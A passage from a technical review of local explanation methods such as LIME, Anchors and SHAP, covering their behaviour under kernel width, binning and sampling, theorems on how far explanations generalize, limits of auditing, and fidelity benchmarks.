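| 10-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

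The two sets have the same size, so a similarity of 0.82 means that they share about 90% of their words, and 0.32 means about half. The paper presents these figures as confirming the theory. That seems fair for uncertain predictions but generous for confident ones, where the code chooses randomly among short rules. The link to gradients is an experimental finding without a proof. It also held in a smaller test on 50 restaurant reviews, in which the language model BERT filled the gaps with real words instead of placeholders. The similarity was 0.83, although the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to compute.

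### LIME's weights with unlimited samples

Garreau and several co-authors have proved that LIME's weights for tables, text and images settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they give a formula for those values in each case. The proofs assume that the model's output is bounded. They also assume that LIME uses plain least squares to fit its weighted sum on all the features, so they don't cover its option of selecting a few features first.

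The formula is easiest to read when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally. For a table with p bins per column, Garreau and von Luxburg show in their study of the default code that a column's weight is then

p/(p − 1) · (average output when the column is in the explained input's bin − average output overall)

In the earlier four-feature model, p is 2, and the average output is 0.625 when a = 1 and 0.4375 overall. The formula gives 2 × (0.625 − 0.4375) = 3/8, which matches the weight found by hand.

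The full formula implies that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so one can understand LIME's output for a random forest by working it out for single trees. It also implies that a column the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. This is true even if the column is a perfect copy of one the model uses, because tabular LIME draws each column separately. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, where x₁ always equals x₂ and the model uses x₂ but not x₁, LIME would correctly give x₁ no weight.

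Tabular LIME gives the same explanation for any two inputs that fall into the same bins. If the model's output varies within those bins, the surrogate cannot match it at every point.

### When an influential feature gets no weight

For a linear model, the natural hope is that LIME returns the model's own coefficients. On tables it returns each coefficient λ multiplied by a factor that depends on the bins:

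weight = λ · (mean of the explained input's bin − average of the other bins' means)

The "mean" of a bin here is the mean of the samples LIME draws from it. For linear models, the weights in the default code do not depend on the kernel width.

Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. With the default four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. If the model's coefficient for the column is λ, an input with the value 1 gets a weight of 3.3λ, and one with the value 9 gets 10λ. At −1 the weight is −3.3λ, so its sign changes even though λ is the same. With five bins, the value 1 falls in the middle bin and its weight is zero, however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on a linear model with ten columns, where moving from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero.

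The default setting can also drop a feature that the model uses if the data are skewed. If the samples from four income bins average $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000, then for someone in the third bin the other three also average $40,000, and income drops out of that person's explanation. The zero is defensible as meaning that this income is typical and moves the prediction neither up nor down. But a reader who concludes that the model ignores income would be wrong, and would misjudge how it treats the next applicant.

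LIME behaves better on text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that for a linear model, the weight LIME gives a word is roughly 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value, and that other words contribute almost nothing to it. For example, a word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 gets a weight of about 0.8. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel and a document in which no single word dominates, but the result also matched the paper's experiments at the default kernel width.

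LIME and Anchors can rank the same words differently because a word's TF-IDF value grows with its number of occurrences, while the order in which Anchors adds words does not depend on that number. If the review with "good" and "superb" contains "good" twice, LIME ranks "good" first, by 10.4 to 6.3 before scaling, but Anchors still adds "superb" first. Both orders are correct given how each method samples, since LIME deletes both occurrences of "good" together and Anchors deletes them separately.

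### The kernel width

In the first of these analyses, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that changing the width alone can bring a feature's weight close to zero. They studied a simplified tabular LIME that draws samples from a single bell curve and weights them by their actual distance from the explained input, not by the number of differing bins. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a width of 1 gave the two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second weight was close to zero while the first was not.

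This happens because the weighted average of the samples moves from the explained value towards the mean of the data as the kernel widens. If it reaches the exact centre of the explained value's bin, samples inside and outside the bin have the same average, so knowing whether a sample is in the bin doesn't help predict the output. For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a bin from 0 to 0.674 and an explained value of 0.43, the weighted average reaches the centre of the bin at a kernel width of about 0.53.

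The default code does not have this fault with linear models, but its width still matters with non-linear ones. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth non-linear model on wine data and found a column whose weight changed sign as the width varied. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same with the word "came" in a text, whose weight was negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). They know of no principled way to choose the width, and consider the default for text unsatisfactory in many respects.

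The study of the default code recommends a wide kernel for tables, because very narrow ones push all weights towards zero. However, a wide kernel makes the explanation much less local. At the default width, which the paper gives as √(0.75d) for d columns, a sample that differs from the explained input in every column still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample in all the same bins.

### Models in which features act together

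A wide kernel creates a second artefact in models built from if-then splits, such as decision trees. For example, a model might have two columns with four bins each and output 1 only when both columns are in their top bins. If an input's first column is in the top bin and its second is in the bottom one, the model outputs 0, and changing the first column alone makes no difference. Yet at the default width, the formula from Garreau and von Luxburg gives the first column a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.32 when both columns are in their top bins. A reader could easily conclude that the first column is pushing the prediction up. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such partial matches to be rarer in tables with many columns.

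LIME handles combinations of words in text sensibly. When a model requires k words, LIME gives each of them a weight of about 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)) and other words almost none, according to Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for a long document and a wide kernel. The weight is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two words and 0.3 for each of three. Repeating a word doesn't change these weights. In the review with five occurrences of "very", where the anchor shrinks to {"good"}, LIME would give "very" and "good" about 0.5 each.

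They also work through a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, the formula gives "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. The order is reasonable, but the weights do not show that "about" and "everything" affect the output only when both are present.

LIME's weights shrink faster for images. *What does LIME really see in images?* considers a detector that outputs 1 when all the pixels of a given shape are bright. If the shape extends over k patches and blanking any one of them turns the detector off, each patch gets a weight of about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is only about 0.06 for five patches.

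A patch can also get a weight near zero because of what replaces it. Suppose the model recognises a scene from a stretch of uniform blue sky. LIME's default fill, the patch's average colour, looks the same as the original, so the output does not change and the sky appears irrelevant. A contrasting fill colour would avoid this but make the pictures stranger.

### The number of samples

All these formulas describe LIME with unlimited samples, and the theorems guarantee little at the sample sizes people use. For text, the number of samples that guarantees Mardaoui and Garreau's result includes the factor exp(10/ν²). At the default width of ν = 0.25, this factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, but the software draws 5,000 samples. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a modified LIME, derives a different sample bound for the original method that grows at least sixteenfold with each additional feature. Both bounds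 give sufficient sample sizes, so LIME may need fewer. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments on reviews of about 30 distinct words, the weights from 100 runs, with 5,000 samples per run, clustered around the predicted values.

That agreement depends on the model. A shape detector that outputs 1 only when ten specific patches are all present will do so, on average, for one in 1,024 of LIME's random images. LIME samples 1,000 images by default, so more than a third of runs would contain no such image, and LIME would then give every patch a weight of zero.

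## Theorems on how far a local explanation carries to other inputs

The formulas for LIME and Anchors hold for models simple enough to write down. Other theorems assume much less about the model and cover families of explainers. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* gives a reason to expect such general results. It shows that LIME and seven other popular methods all fit a simple function to the model near an input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

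Any explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it somewhere. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) turns this into a theorem about changes in the population of inputs. Suppose an explanation has an average error of 0.02 on the original inputs, but 0.5 on some set of inputs where it disagrees with the model. If a fifth of a new population comes from that set, the average error on the new population is at least 0.1. Every simplified explanation therefore fails on some population, though users may never encounter it.

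### Average error at new inputs

In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) train models to be easier to explain by adding a penalty that grows when a weighted sum fits the model poorly around the training points. They also prove an early bound on how well a good fit around those points carries over to new ones.

Write r(x) for the mean squared error of the best weighted sum in the neighbourhood of x. If the variance of the model's output is at most C in every neighbourhood, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

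average r over all inputs ≤ average r over n sampled inputs + C · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The best weighted sum does at least as well as a constant, so r always lies between 0 and C. The theorem then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If the model outputs a probability, C is at most 0.25, and with 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.01.

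Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality requires inputs that had no influence on the model, so the argument works for fresh inputs but not for the training points to which Plumb and colleagues apply it. More importantly for users, the bound covers the case where every new input gets its own explanation, and it gives no guarantee when someone applies one input's explanation to another.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, study that kind of reuse. The usual measure, neighbourhood fidelity, explains a real input and tests the explanation on artificial points around it. Their mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) starts from a real input x, draws a point x′ near it, computes the explanation at x′ and applies it to x:

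MNF = average of (f(x) − gₓ′(x))², over real inputs x and points x′ near x

Here gₓ′ is the explanation computed at x′. Despite the name, MNF is an error, so lower is better. For a loan applicant, it measures how well an explanation of the model's score for a slightly different, possibly fictional applicant predicts the real applicant's score.

The swap matters when features are correlated. In a variant of Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, x₁ and x₂ always match in real data, the model outputs x₂, and every explanation is "the output equals x₁". The MNF is zero because it tests explanations only on real inputs. Neighbourhood fidelity, with independent noise of variance 0.01 added to each feature, gives an error of 0.02. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that MNF does not test unrealistic inputs, since models often behave erratically there and an explanation fitted to that behaviour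 can become less accurate on real inputs. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the model's output on real data, but it is a weakness for measuring faithfulness, because MNF assigns zero error to an explanation that names a feature the model ignores.

Their bound is for explainers that fit every explanation to the same finite set of m real inputs, giving more weight to the nearby ones, as a method called MAPLE does. Such an explainer can overfit. LIME can draw as many perturbed samples as it likes and query the model on each, so it does not face this problem as long as the test inputs also come from its own sampling distribution. The bound is

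MNF on new inputs ≤ MNF on the m inputs + O(ρ · R · ln m)

R is the Rademacher complexity of the functions that can serve as explanations, which measures how well they can match random labels. It usually shrinks as 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and runs from 1 when they all coincide to √m when none overlap. The proof relies on the fact that when neighbourhoods overlap, the same explanation has to work for several real inputs, which leaves less freedom to fit each one separately.

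In a simple case where every neighbourhood holds a share s of the data, ρ is 1/√s. Apart from the logarithm, the last term then shrinks as 1/√(sm), where sm is the number of sampled inputs in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 inputs and neighbourhoods that each hold 1% of them, the explanations are about as reliable as 100 inputs allow.

Li and colleagues tested this with neural networks on several regression datasets, fitting explanations to one half of the test data and measuring MNF on the other half. In most cases the gap between the halves narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. As the width grew, the error rose steadily on the half used for fitting but fell over part of the range on the other half. A very small neighbourhood can therefore produce an explanation that fits its own data very well but new inputs poorly. The theorem covers only the average over many explanations, and it guarantees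 nothing for images, because their neighbourhoods hardly overlap at practical widths.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Squared error suits numerical outputs. For labels, Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures over a population of test inputs. Consistency is the chance that an input with the same explanation as input x also has the same prediction. Sufficiency is the chance that an input to which x's explanation applies has the same prediction, even if the explainer would explain that input differently. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photographs given this explanation that the model also labels "savannah", while sufficiency is the share of all photographs containing a zebra that get that label.

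An anchor applies to the inputs that satisfy its rule, so the sufficiency at x is by definition the anchor's precision on the chosen population. An explainer's overall sufficiency is therefore the average precision of its anchors over x. Consistency can be higher or lower than precision.

Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only consistency for LIME, because a list of weights does not define which inputs it applies to. LIME's consistency is imperfect, since two inputs with the same simplified description get the same surrogate even if the model's predictions for them differ. SHAP, which divides the gap between a prediction and a fixed baseline among the features, has perfect consistency, because adding the shares to the baseline recovers the prediction. Perfect consistency is weak evidence of a good explanation, however, since an explainer that repeated the entire input would also achieve it.

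Both measures can be estimated from a sample of n inputs. For each input, the estimator finds the other inputs in the sample that share its explanation (for consistency) or to which its explanation applies (for sufficiency), and records the share with the same prediction. An input with no such companion scores zero. The final estimate is the average score, and its mean squared error is at most

4/n + (Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)))²

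where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive explanation π and q(π) is the share to which it applies, or which also receive it if the measure is consistency. The second term comes from explanations without companions in the sample. A sample of (12/ε) · ln(3/ε) inputs per possible explanation brings the total below ε. With 100 possible explanations and ε = 0.01, that is about 680,000 inputs.

Much smaller samples are often enough. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both model and explanation, so the true value of both measures was 1. With 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate after very few samples, but with 2,048 leaves it took 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9. The exponential term predicts about 4,700 samples if all leaves are equally common, which is much closer than the general sample bound.

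If every input has its own explanation, no sample is large enough to estimate sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. In an experiment on film reviews, an explainer that returned the whole review as its explanation scored 0 on both measures, although its true score was 1. For sufficiency, Anchors scored 0.61, compared with 0.71 for an explainer that returned the word with the largest coefficient and 0.48 for one that always returned the first word. Rare explanations lower all these scores, so 0.61 underestimates Anchors' average precision.

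For one man in the adult dataset, an anchor with a precision threshold of 0.5 applied to 7,438 test records, 95% of which had the same prediction as he did. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased precision to 98%, but the new anchor applied to only 1,690 records, less than a quarter as many. One of its conditions was an upper limit on "fnlwgt", a census sampling weight that is meaningless to an ordinary reader.

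The most consistent explainer can also change with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues compared four explainers on two groups of adult test records, one of mostly lower earners and one with roughly equal numbers of lower and higher earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in the mostly lower-earning group, at 0.93, and SHAP had the highest in the balanced group, at 0.89.

### What an explanation rules out

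A user may also want to know how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with the class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction at x removes the models that predict something else there, and learning the explanation then removes those for which the explanation would be wrong. The paper calls an explanation informative if this second step lowers the Rademacher complexity of the class.

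To calculate that complexity, one draws n inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the model in the class that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match. It is 1 if the class can match any labels perfectly and 0 if it contains a single model. An explanation that only repeats the prediction leaves the complexity unchanged. So does one that removes a handful of odd models from a huge class, which is why Günther and colleagues ask for more than the exclusion of some models.

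If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with precision below 1 is never informative. For any 1,000 inputs that satisfy a rule with 95% precision, a deep enough tree can put each input in its own leaf, with almost no probability, and give all 1,000 the opposite prediction. Its predictions on the rest of the rule's region can then bring the precision to exactly 95%. The anchor excludes trees for which the rule has a different precision, but the remaining trees can match random labels as well as before.

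This does not contradict an anchor's guarantee. The proof adapts the tree to inputs that are already known, whereas in use the model is fixed before the next input is drawn. If that input is drawn at random from the stated population and satisfies the rule, it has a 95% chance of getting the same prediction, however complicated the model is. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations give no "tangible information" about a complex model. That goes too far for someone who wants to predict the model's next thousand decisions, but it is right for someone concerned with particular people, because an anchor can have 95% precision even if the model gives the opposite prediction to every member of a small group that satisfies the rule.

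A perfect anchor, however, which has a precision of exactly 1, is informative for any class of models if its coverage is positive. No model consistent with such an anchor can give the opposite prediction inside the rule's region, except at points with zero probability, so these models cannot match random labels that require it. For trees of unlimited depth, the complexity falls from 1 to 1 − c/2, where c is the anchor's coverage. A perfect anchor that covers 10% of inputs therefore lowers it only to 0.95. No number of agreeing samples can prove that an anchor is perfect.

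Restricting the class of models also helps. If the user knows that the model is a tree with at most K levels, and therefore at most 2ᴷ leaves, every anchor is informative when n is large enough. A tree that uses all its leaves to match random labels in one corner of the rule's region has none left to adjust its precision elsewhere.

For weighted sums, Günther and colleagues analyse the gradient, which gives the slope of the model's output in each feature at x. They prove that the gradient is informative if slopes are limited in size and change slowly between nearby inputs, but not if the model can be any differentiable function. For example, if the model is a straight line with tiny, steep ripples, the slope at a point reflects the ripples and not the line. They treat LIME as an approximate gradient, but this describes the tabular version only loosely, because its samples spread over the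 whole table and would average out small ripples.

A developer can make a gradient informative by also promising that explanations change little within a stated distance of x. Günther and colleagues consider local explanations unsuitable for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act unless they come with such a promise or an assurance that the model is simple.

### When short, precise rules exist

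An anchor generalizes best to other inputs when it is both precise and short. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) prove when a search can find such anchors, assuming that every feature is binary and all possible inputs are equally likely.

C(f) is the number of features that must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction, averaged over all inputs. The theorem gives an algorithm that takes an error ε and a failure rate δ. For at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, it returns a rule with precision at least 1 − ε. The rule's length is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ, regardless of the total number of features. The running time is also polynomial. This is consistent with known hardness results because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and need not find the shortest rule for each one.

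The proof uses decision trees. Clifford Smyth proved in 2002 that a shallow decision tree can closely imitate a model whose predictions mostly have short guarantees. That tree may still have too many branches to write down, but explaining x requires only the branch that x follows. The algorithm builds this branch one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature that, once fixed, most reduces how often random changes in the other features alter the prediction. The conditions along the branch form the rule. Two branches of one tree never apply to the same input, so these rules cannot conflict as anchors can.

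Blanc and colleagues also show how the basic Anchors search can add irrelevant conditions to a rule. Suppose the model outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular features is 1, and ignores all the others. Fixing both features determines the prediction, but fixing only one leaves the precision at one half, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. The search therefore chooses arbitrarily until it happens to pick one of the two. With 20 features and random tie-breaking, the final rule has eight conditions on average, six of them irrelevant. An eight-condition rule covers 0.4% of inputs, compared with 25% for the correct one. Beam search would solve this example but fails on similar ones.

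The guarantee is weak in practice because, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the proof's bound on the depth of the imitating tree contains a factor of 10¹⁸, more than the number of features in any dataset. The result still holds qualitatively. If short guarantees are typical for a model, an efficient search can find short, precise rules without knowing the model's structure. Real inputs are not equally likely, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that how hard it is to compute explanations of this kind can vary greatly with the distribution of inputs.

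### Checking explanations without access to the model

A company that explains its own decisions has an incentive to make the explanations look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could detect false ones. Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's prediction and explanation for each, but cannot choose inputs to query. The auditor could be a group of job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received.

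"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" describes a local explanation as a region around x and a simple classifier meant to match the model there. For an anchor, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and the classifier always gives the same prediction. An explanation's local loss is the share of real inputs in its region on which the classifier and the model disagree, which for an anchor is 1 minus its precision. An auditor has to estimate how many inputs have explanations with a local loss above some threshold γ.

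The difficulty depends on locality, λ, which is the share of the population inside the smallest region. For an auditor that sees fewer than about

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

inputs, where ε is the permitted error and c₀ and c₁ are constants, there is always some model and some explainer for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. This holds even when all explanations have the form of anchors. For small ε, the requirement is close to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of inputs that grows as 1/λ, so locality is the main obstacle.

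The proof uses the fact that an auditor learns about an explanation only from inputs inside the explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct two families of models that have different shares of bad explanations, but an auditor who has seen only a few inputs per region cannot tell them apart. Any share the auditor reports will therefore be wrong for one of the families.

The anchor with nine conditions for the man near the decision boundary would cover about one person in 500. To see 100 people who satisfy it, an auditor would need data on about 50,000. A large lender's regulator could get that much data, but a group of applicants could not. Since λ is the smallest region, the theorem can make the task look harder than it is. If only a few inputs have tiny regions, an auditor can skip them with little effect on the estimate.

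In high dimensions, nearly all regions can contain only a tiny share of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of data spread evenly over three closely spaced nested spheres, with one label on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. They explain a point on the outer sphere with a straight boundary inside a ball. In a large ball, the spheres curve enough that a straight boundary misclassifies many points, while a ball small enough for the surfaces to look flat contains almost no data. They prove that in d dimensions, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. This bound is about one input in 20,000 for ten dimensions and less than one in a billion for twenty.

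Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable on tables with few columns but not on images. For images, the rule's region consists mostly of unrealistic composites, and a real photograph almost never falls inside it. They recommend giving auditors more access to the model. An auditor who can query the model on chosen inputs doesn't have to wait for those inputs to appear, and can check an anchor on samples from the perturbation distribution with a modest number of queries. However, these artificial inputs do not replace the missing real ones. An explanation that passes the audit can still mislead, for example by naming a proxy for race.

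### Worst cases and real models

The most pessimistic of these proofs use models that nobody would train on purpose, such as trees with a separate leaf for each of 1,000 inputs. Real models can be far smoother. In a later version of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2020) report that their training penalty reduced the error of local explanations on test inputs by at least 25%, usually with no loss of accuracy. In the workshop version by Plumb and colleagues, the penalty cut the error of LIME's explanations from 0.140 to 0.057 for a model that predicts house prices, while the model's own error rose from 0.14 to 0.15. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, the explanation error fell from 0.182 to 0.051, and the model's accuracy was 83% with and without the penalty.

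Worst-case bounds can also overstate how quickly the error grows. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* proves that a weighted sum that fits well around x also fits well on inputs that share the selected features' values with x. The bound weakens exponentially as the explanation includes more features, but in the paper's experiments the error did not grow exponentially for explanations of a length people would read. When the explanations met a side condition that the paper calls admissibility, a small fitting error reliably indicated a small error on the inputs that share those values.

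Smoothness does not remove every obstacle. The three spheres dataset and its labelling rule are simple, and the regions shrink because of the number of dimensions, not because the model is erratic. In Günther and colleagues' framework, smoothness also helps only a user who knows about it. A lender's model may give similar applicants similar predictions, but an applicant who has only a prediction and an explanation cannot tell. They would have to trust the lender or rely on someone who can query the model.

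## Fidelity tests around the explained input

Anyone who can query a model can check an explanation against it. Some researchers build a model whose reasoning they already know and test whether the explainer recovers it, which is evidence about faithfulness. Others take a model they do not understand, generate inputs near the explained one, and measure how well the surrogate's outputs match the model's, which is evidence only about fidelity.

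### Models that use a known set of features

The 2016 LIME paper contains an early test of the first type. Ribeiro and colleagues used two datasets, one of 2,000 book reviews and one of 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained models on 1,600 reviews from each dataset to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then explained the predictions for the other 400. The models were logistic regression and decision trees, which a person can read, and each was limited to at most ten features for any one review. Each explainer could also name up to ten features, and its score was recall, the share of the features used by the model that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both datasets.

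The alternatives to LIME did worse. One removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It had particularly low recall on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect a word that matters only when another is also missing.

This is good evidence that LIME finds the words a sparse text model uses, but recall doesn't penalize extra words. If a tree uses four words in a review and LIME lists those four and six others, its recall is still 100%. Recall also ignores the signs and sizes of the weights.

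A second experiment in the same paper did use the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, removed those features from a review, and recorded whether the model's prediction changed. They then removed the same features from LIME's weighted sum and checked whether its prediction changed too. LIME predicted the model's response better than the alternatives did for all four types of model tested, on both datasets. These shortened reviews closely resemble the samples used to fit LIME's weights, so the result provides little evidence about LIME's accuracy on reviews written by other people.

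Recall would be an unfair test of anchors, because a correct anchor can leave out words that the model uses. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) ran the default code of LIME and Anchors 100 times on small text models with known answers. When a model's prediction depended on one word, both methods found it. Another model predicted "positive" if a review contained either one particular word or both of two others. On a review with all three words, Anchors returned only the word that is enough by itself. That rule is correct, but its recall would be one third.

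In a logistic model where one word had a much larger coefficient than the rest, LIME gave that word a large weight and the others small ones, while Anchors again returned only that word. The paper concludes that LIME captures more information, which is true if information is measured by the number of relevant words in the explanation.

### Disagreement about the right answer

*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020) generates artificial classifiers that are transparent by design, so the researcher knows the reason for each decision in advance. For tabular data, the classifier is a formula. Guidotti finds the point on the decision boundary closest to the explained input and takes the formula's slopes there as the true importance of each feature.

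Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, reject slopes as the ground truth. For a formula such as 2x₀ − x₁, the slopes are the same everywhere, so every input gets the same "true" explanation. They prefer each feature's contribution, its coefficient multiplied by its value, which shows how the score came about rather than how it would respond to small changes in the input. At x₀ = 0.1 and x₁ = 3, x₀ is the more important feature by slope (2 against −1), but x₁ is more important by contribution (0.2 against −3). An explainer can therefore pass a test based on one measure and fail a test based on the other.

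Other benchmarks fix the data-generating rule rather than the model. For a 2025 doctoral project, Moustafa built 11 artificial datasets to compare LIME and Anchors (*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*). Each has 10,000 rows and 48 features, and different rules determine the labels for different groups of rows. An explanation scores higher if it includes the features in the relevant rule, ranks them correctly and leaves out other features. Moustafa reports that the two methods differ but gives no figures.

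This design is flawed because a model trained on the data may not have learned the rule, a problem Rahnama and colleagues point out for artificial data in general. Moustafa deliberately chose datasets on which a standard model's performance ranged from worst to best. On the hardest datasets, an explanation that faithfully listed the wrong features a poor model uses would score badly.

### Linear models

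Rahnama and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each feature's true contribution from the trained model. They used 20 regression and 20 classification datasets, all tabular. A linear regression is a sum of feature contributions. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, also become sums if one explains the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities) instead of the probability. Rahnama and colleagues scored each explainer by the rank correlation between the sizes of its weights and the sizes of the true contributions, averaged over the test inputs. The score is 1 if the explainer ranks the features correctly and about 0 if it ranks them at random. For comparison, they also tested SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles one column and records the average change in output.

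| Model explained | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Rahnama and colleagues expect a sound explainer to score above 0.7 and never below 0.5. LIME scored above 0.7 on every regression dataset. They conclude that all three methods fail a basic sanity check on the classification datasets.

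That conclusion needs qualifying, because the average for logistic regression combines two groups of datasets with very different scores. Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical columns, and on these LIME scored between 0.70 and 0.92, averaging 0.84. The other 14 include categorical columns such as occupation, and on these LIME averaged 0.01 and never scored above 0.49. The log-odds of a logistic regression are exactly linear in both groups, so curvature in the model can't be the cause of the difference.

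The benchmark's ground truth is probably part of the cause. Rahnama and colleagues gave each category its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 if not. They multiplied each column's value by its coefficient to get its contribution, so a category that does not apply always contributes zero. LIME instead compares the score when the column is 0 with the score when it is 1. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a logistic regression with two binary features that both have a coefficient of 0.422. For the input (1, 0), the contributions are 0.422 and 0. If both values are equally common in LIME's samples, its weights for the log-odds are 0.422 and −0.422. The benchmark counts the second weight as an error, though it correctly shows that the score would be higher if the second feature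 were 1.

In the 2021 version, LIME's average for logistic regression also fell from 0.50 to 0.15 when numerical columns were scaled to run from 0 to 1 instead of to have an average of zero. The models' accuracy barely changed. The new scale moves the zero point from a column's average to its minimum. This changes every contribution in the answer key but should hardly affect LIME, because its weights compare one bin with the others. Permutation importance fell similarly, from 0.55 to 0.17, but SHAP stayed at 0.40, so the zero point doesn't explain everything. The 0.50 is also almost twice the 0.26 reported in the journal version for the same 20 datasets, so the benchmark is evidently sensitive to details of the set-up.

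Some of the failures do seem to come from LIME itself. Spambase, a dataset for detecting junk mail, has 58 numerical columns and no categorical ones. LIME scored 0.86 on it for logistic regression but −0.39 for naive Bayes. In naive Bayes, a feature's contribution is a curved function of its value, which one weight per bin describes less well. Averages can also hide large differences between inputs. On the adult census data, LIME's scores for individual people ranged from nearly the worst possible to nearly the best.

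### Fidelity at different distances

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME's surrogate matched the model less well close to the explained input than farther away, the opposite of what one would expect from a local surrogate. They used the half-moons dataset, 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, with one class in each. They trained a random forest on part of the dataset and applied LIME to the forest's predictions at three points.

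With only two features, the surrogate's decision boundary is a straight line, and the forest's is a curve that bends between the crescents. LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the nearby parts of the curve ran in different directions. At one point, the line sloped upwards where the closest part of the curve sloped downwards, which means LIME got the direction of one feature's influence wrong relative to the other's.

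Laugel and colleagues then drew new points evenly inside a circle around each explained input and measured how well the surrogate's output separated the forest's two classes there. The surrogates did markedly worse in small circles than in large ones, with errors concentrated where the local boundary runs in a different direction from the overall one.

Laugel and colleagues trace this to LIME's sampling over the whole dataset, which means only the distance weights make the fit local. These weights fall slowly with distance. The default kernel width is 0.75√d for d columns, or 1.06 for two, and the software's weighting formula then gives a sample one standard deviation away 64% of the full weight. Even for an input at the centre of normally distributed data, samples within 0.3 standard deviations carry only about 8% of the total weight, so the fit depends mostly on points further out. Features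 that matter across the whole dataset therefore outweigh features that matter only nearby, such as those a decision tree uses just above its leaves.

Narrowing the kernel helped on the half-moons dataset, where average fidelity near the explained inputs rose from 0.89 to 0.96. It did little on four real datasets. Fidelity rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on credit data and from 0.64 to 0.67 on news articles, barely changed on cancer data, and fell slightly on tennis matches. A narrower kernel gives distant samples less weight but adds no samples near the input, and there may be few of those when a table has many columns. When Laugel and colleagues instead drew samples around the closest part of the decision boundary, fidelity rose on all five datasets, to between 0.79 and 0.98.

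LIME's explanations may thus describe the model as a whole better than the prediction being explained. *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* tested LIME and SHAP on 304 datasets and similarly found that both gave an understandable picture of the whole model but were imprecise for individual predictions.

### Variation between runs

LIME draws new random samples each time, so two runs on the same input return different weights. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measures this difference on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network as the model. It reports the average cosine similarity between the weights from repeated runs, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. For ordinary LIME, the average ranged from 0.980 on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numbers, to 0.999 on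 several other datasets.

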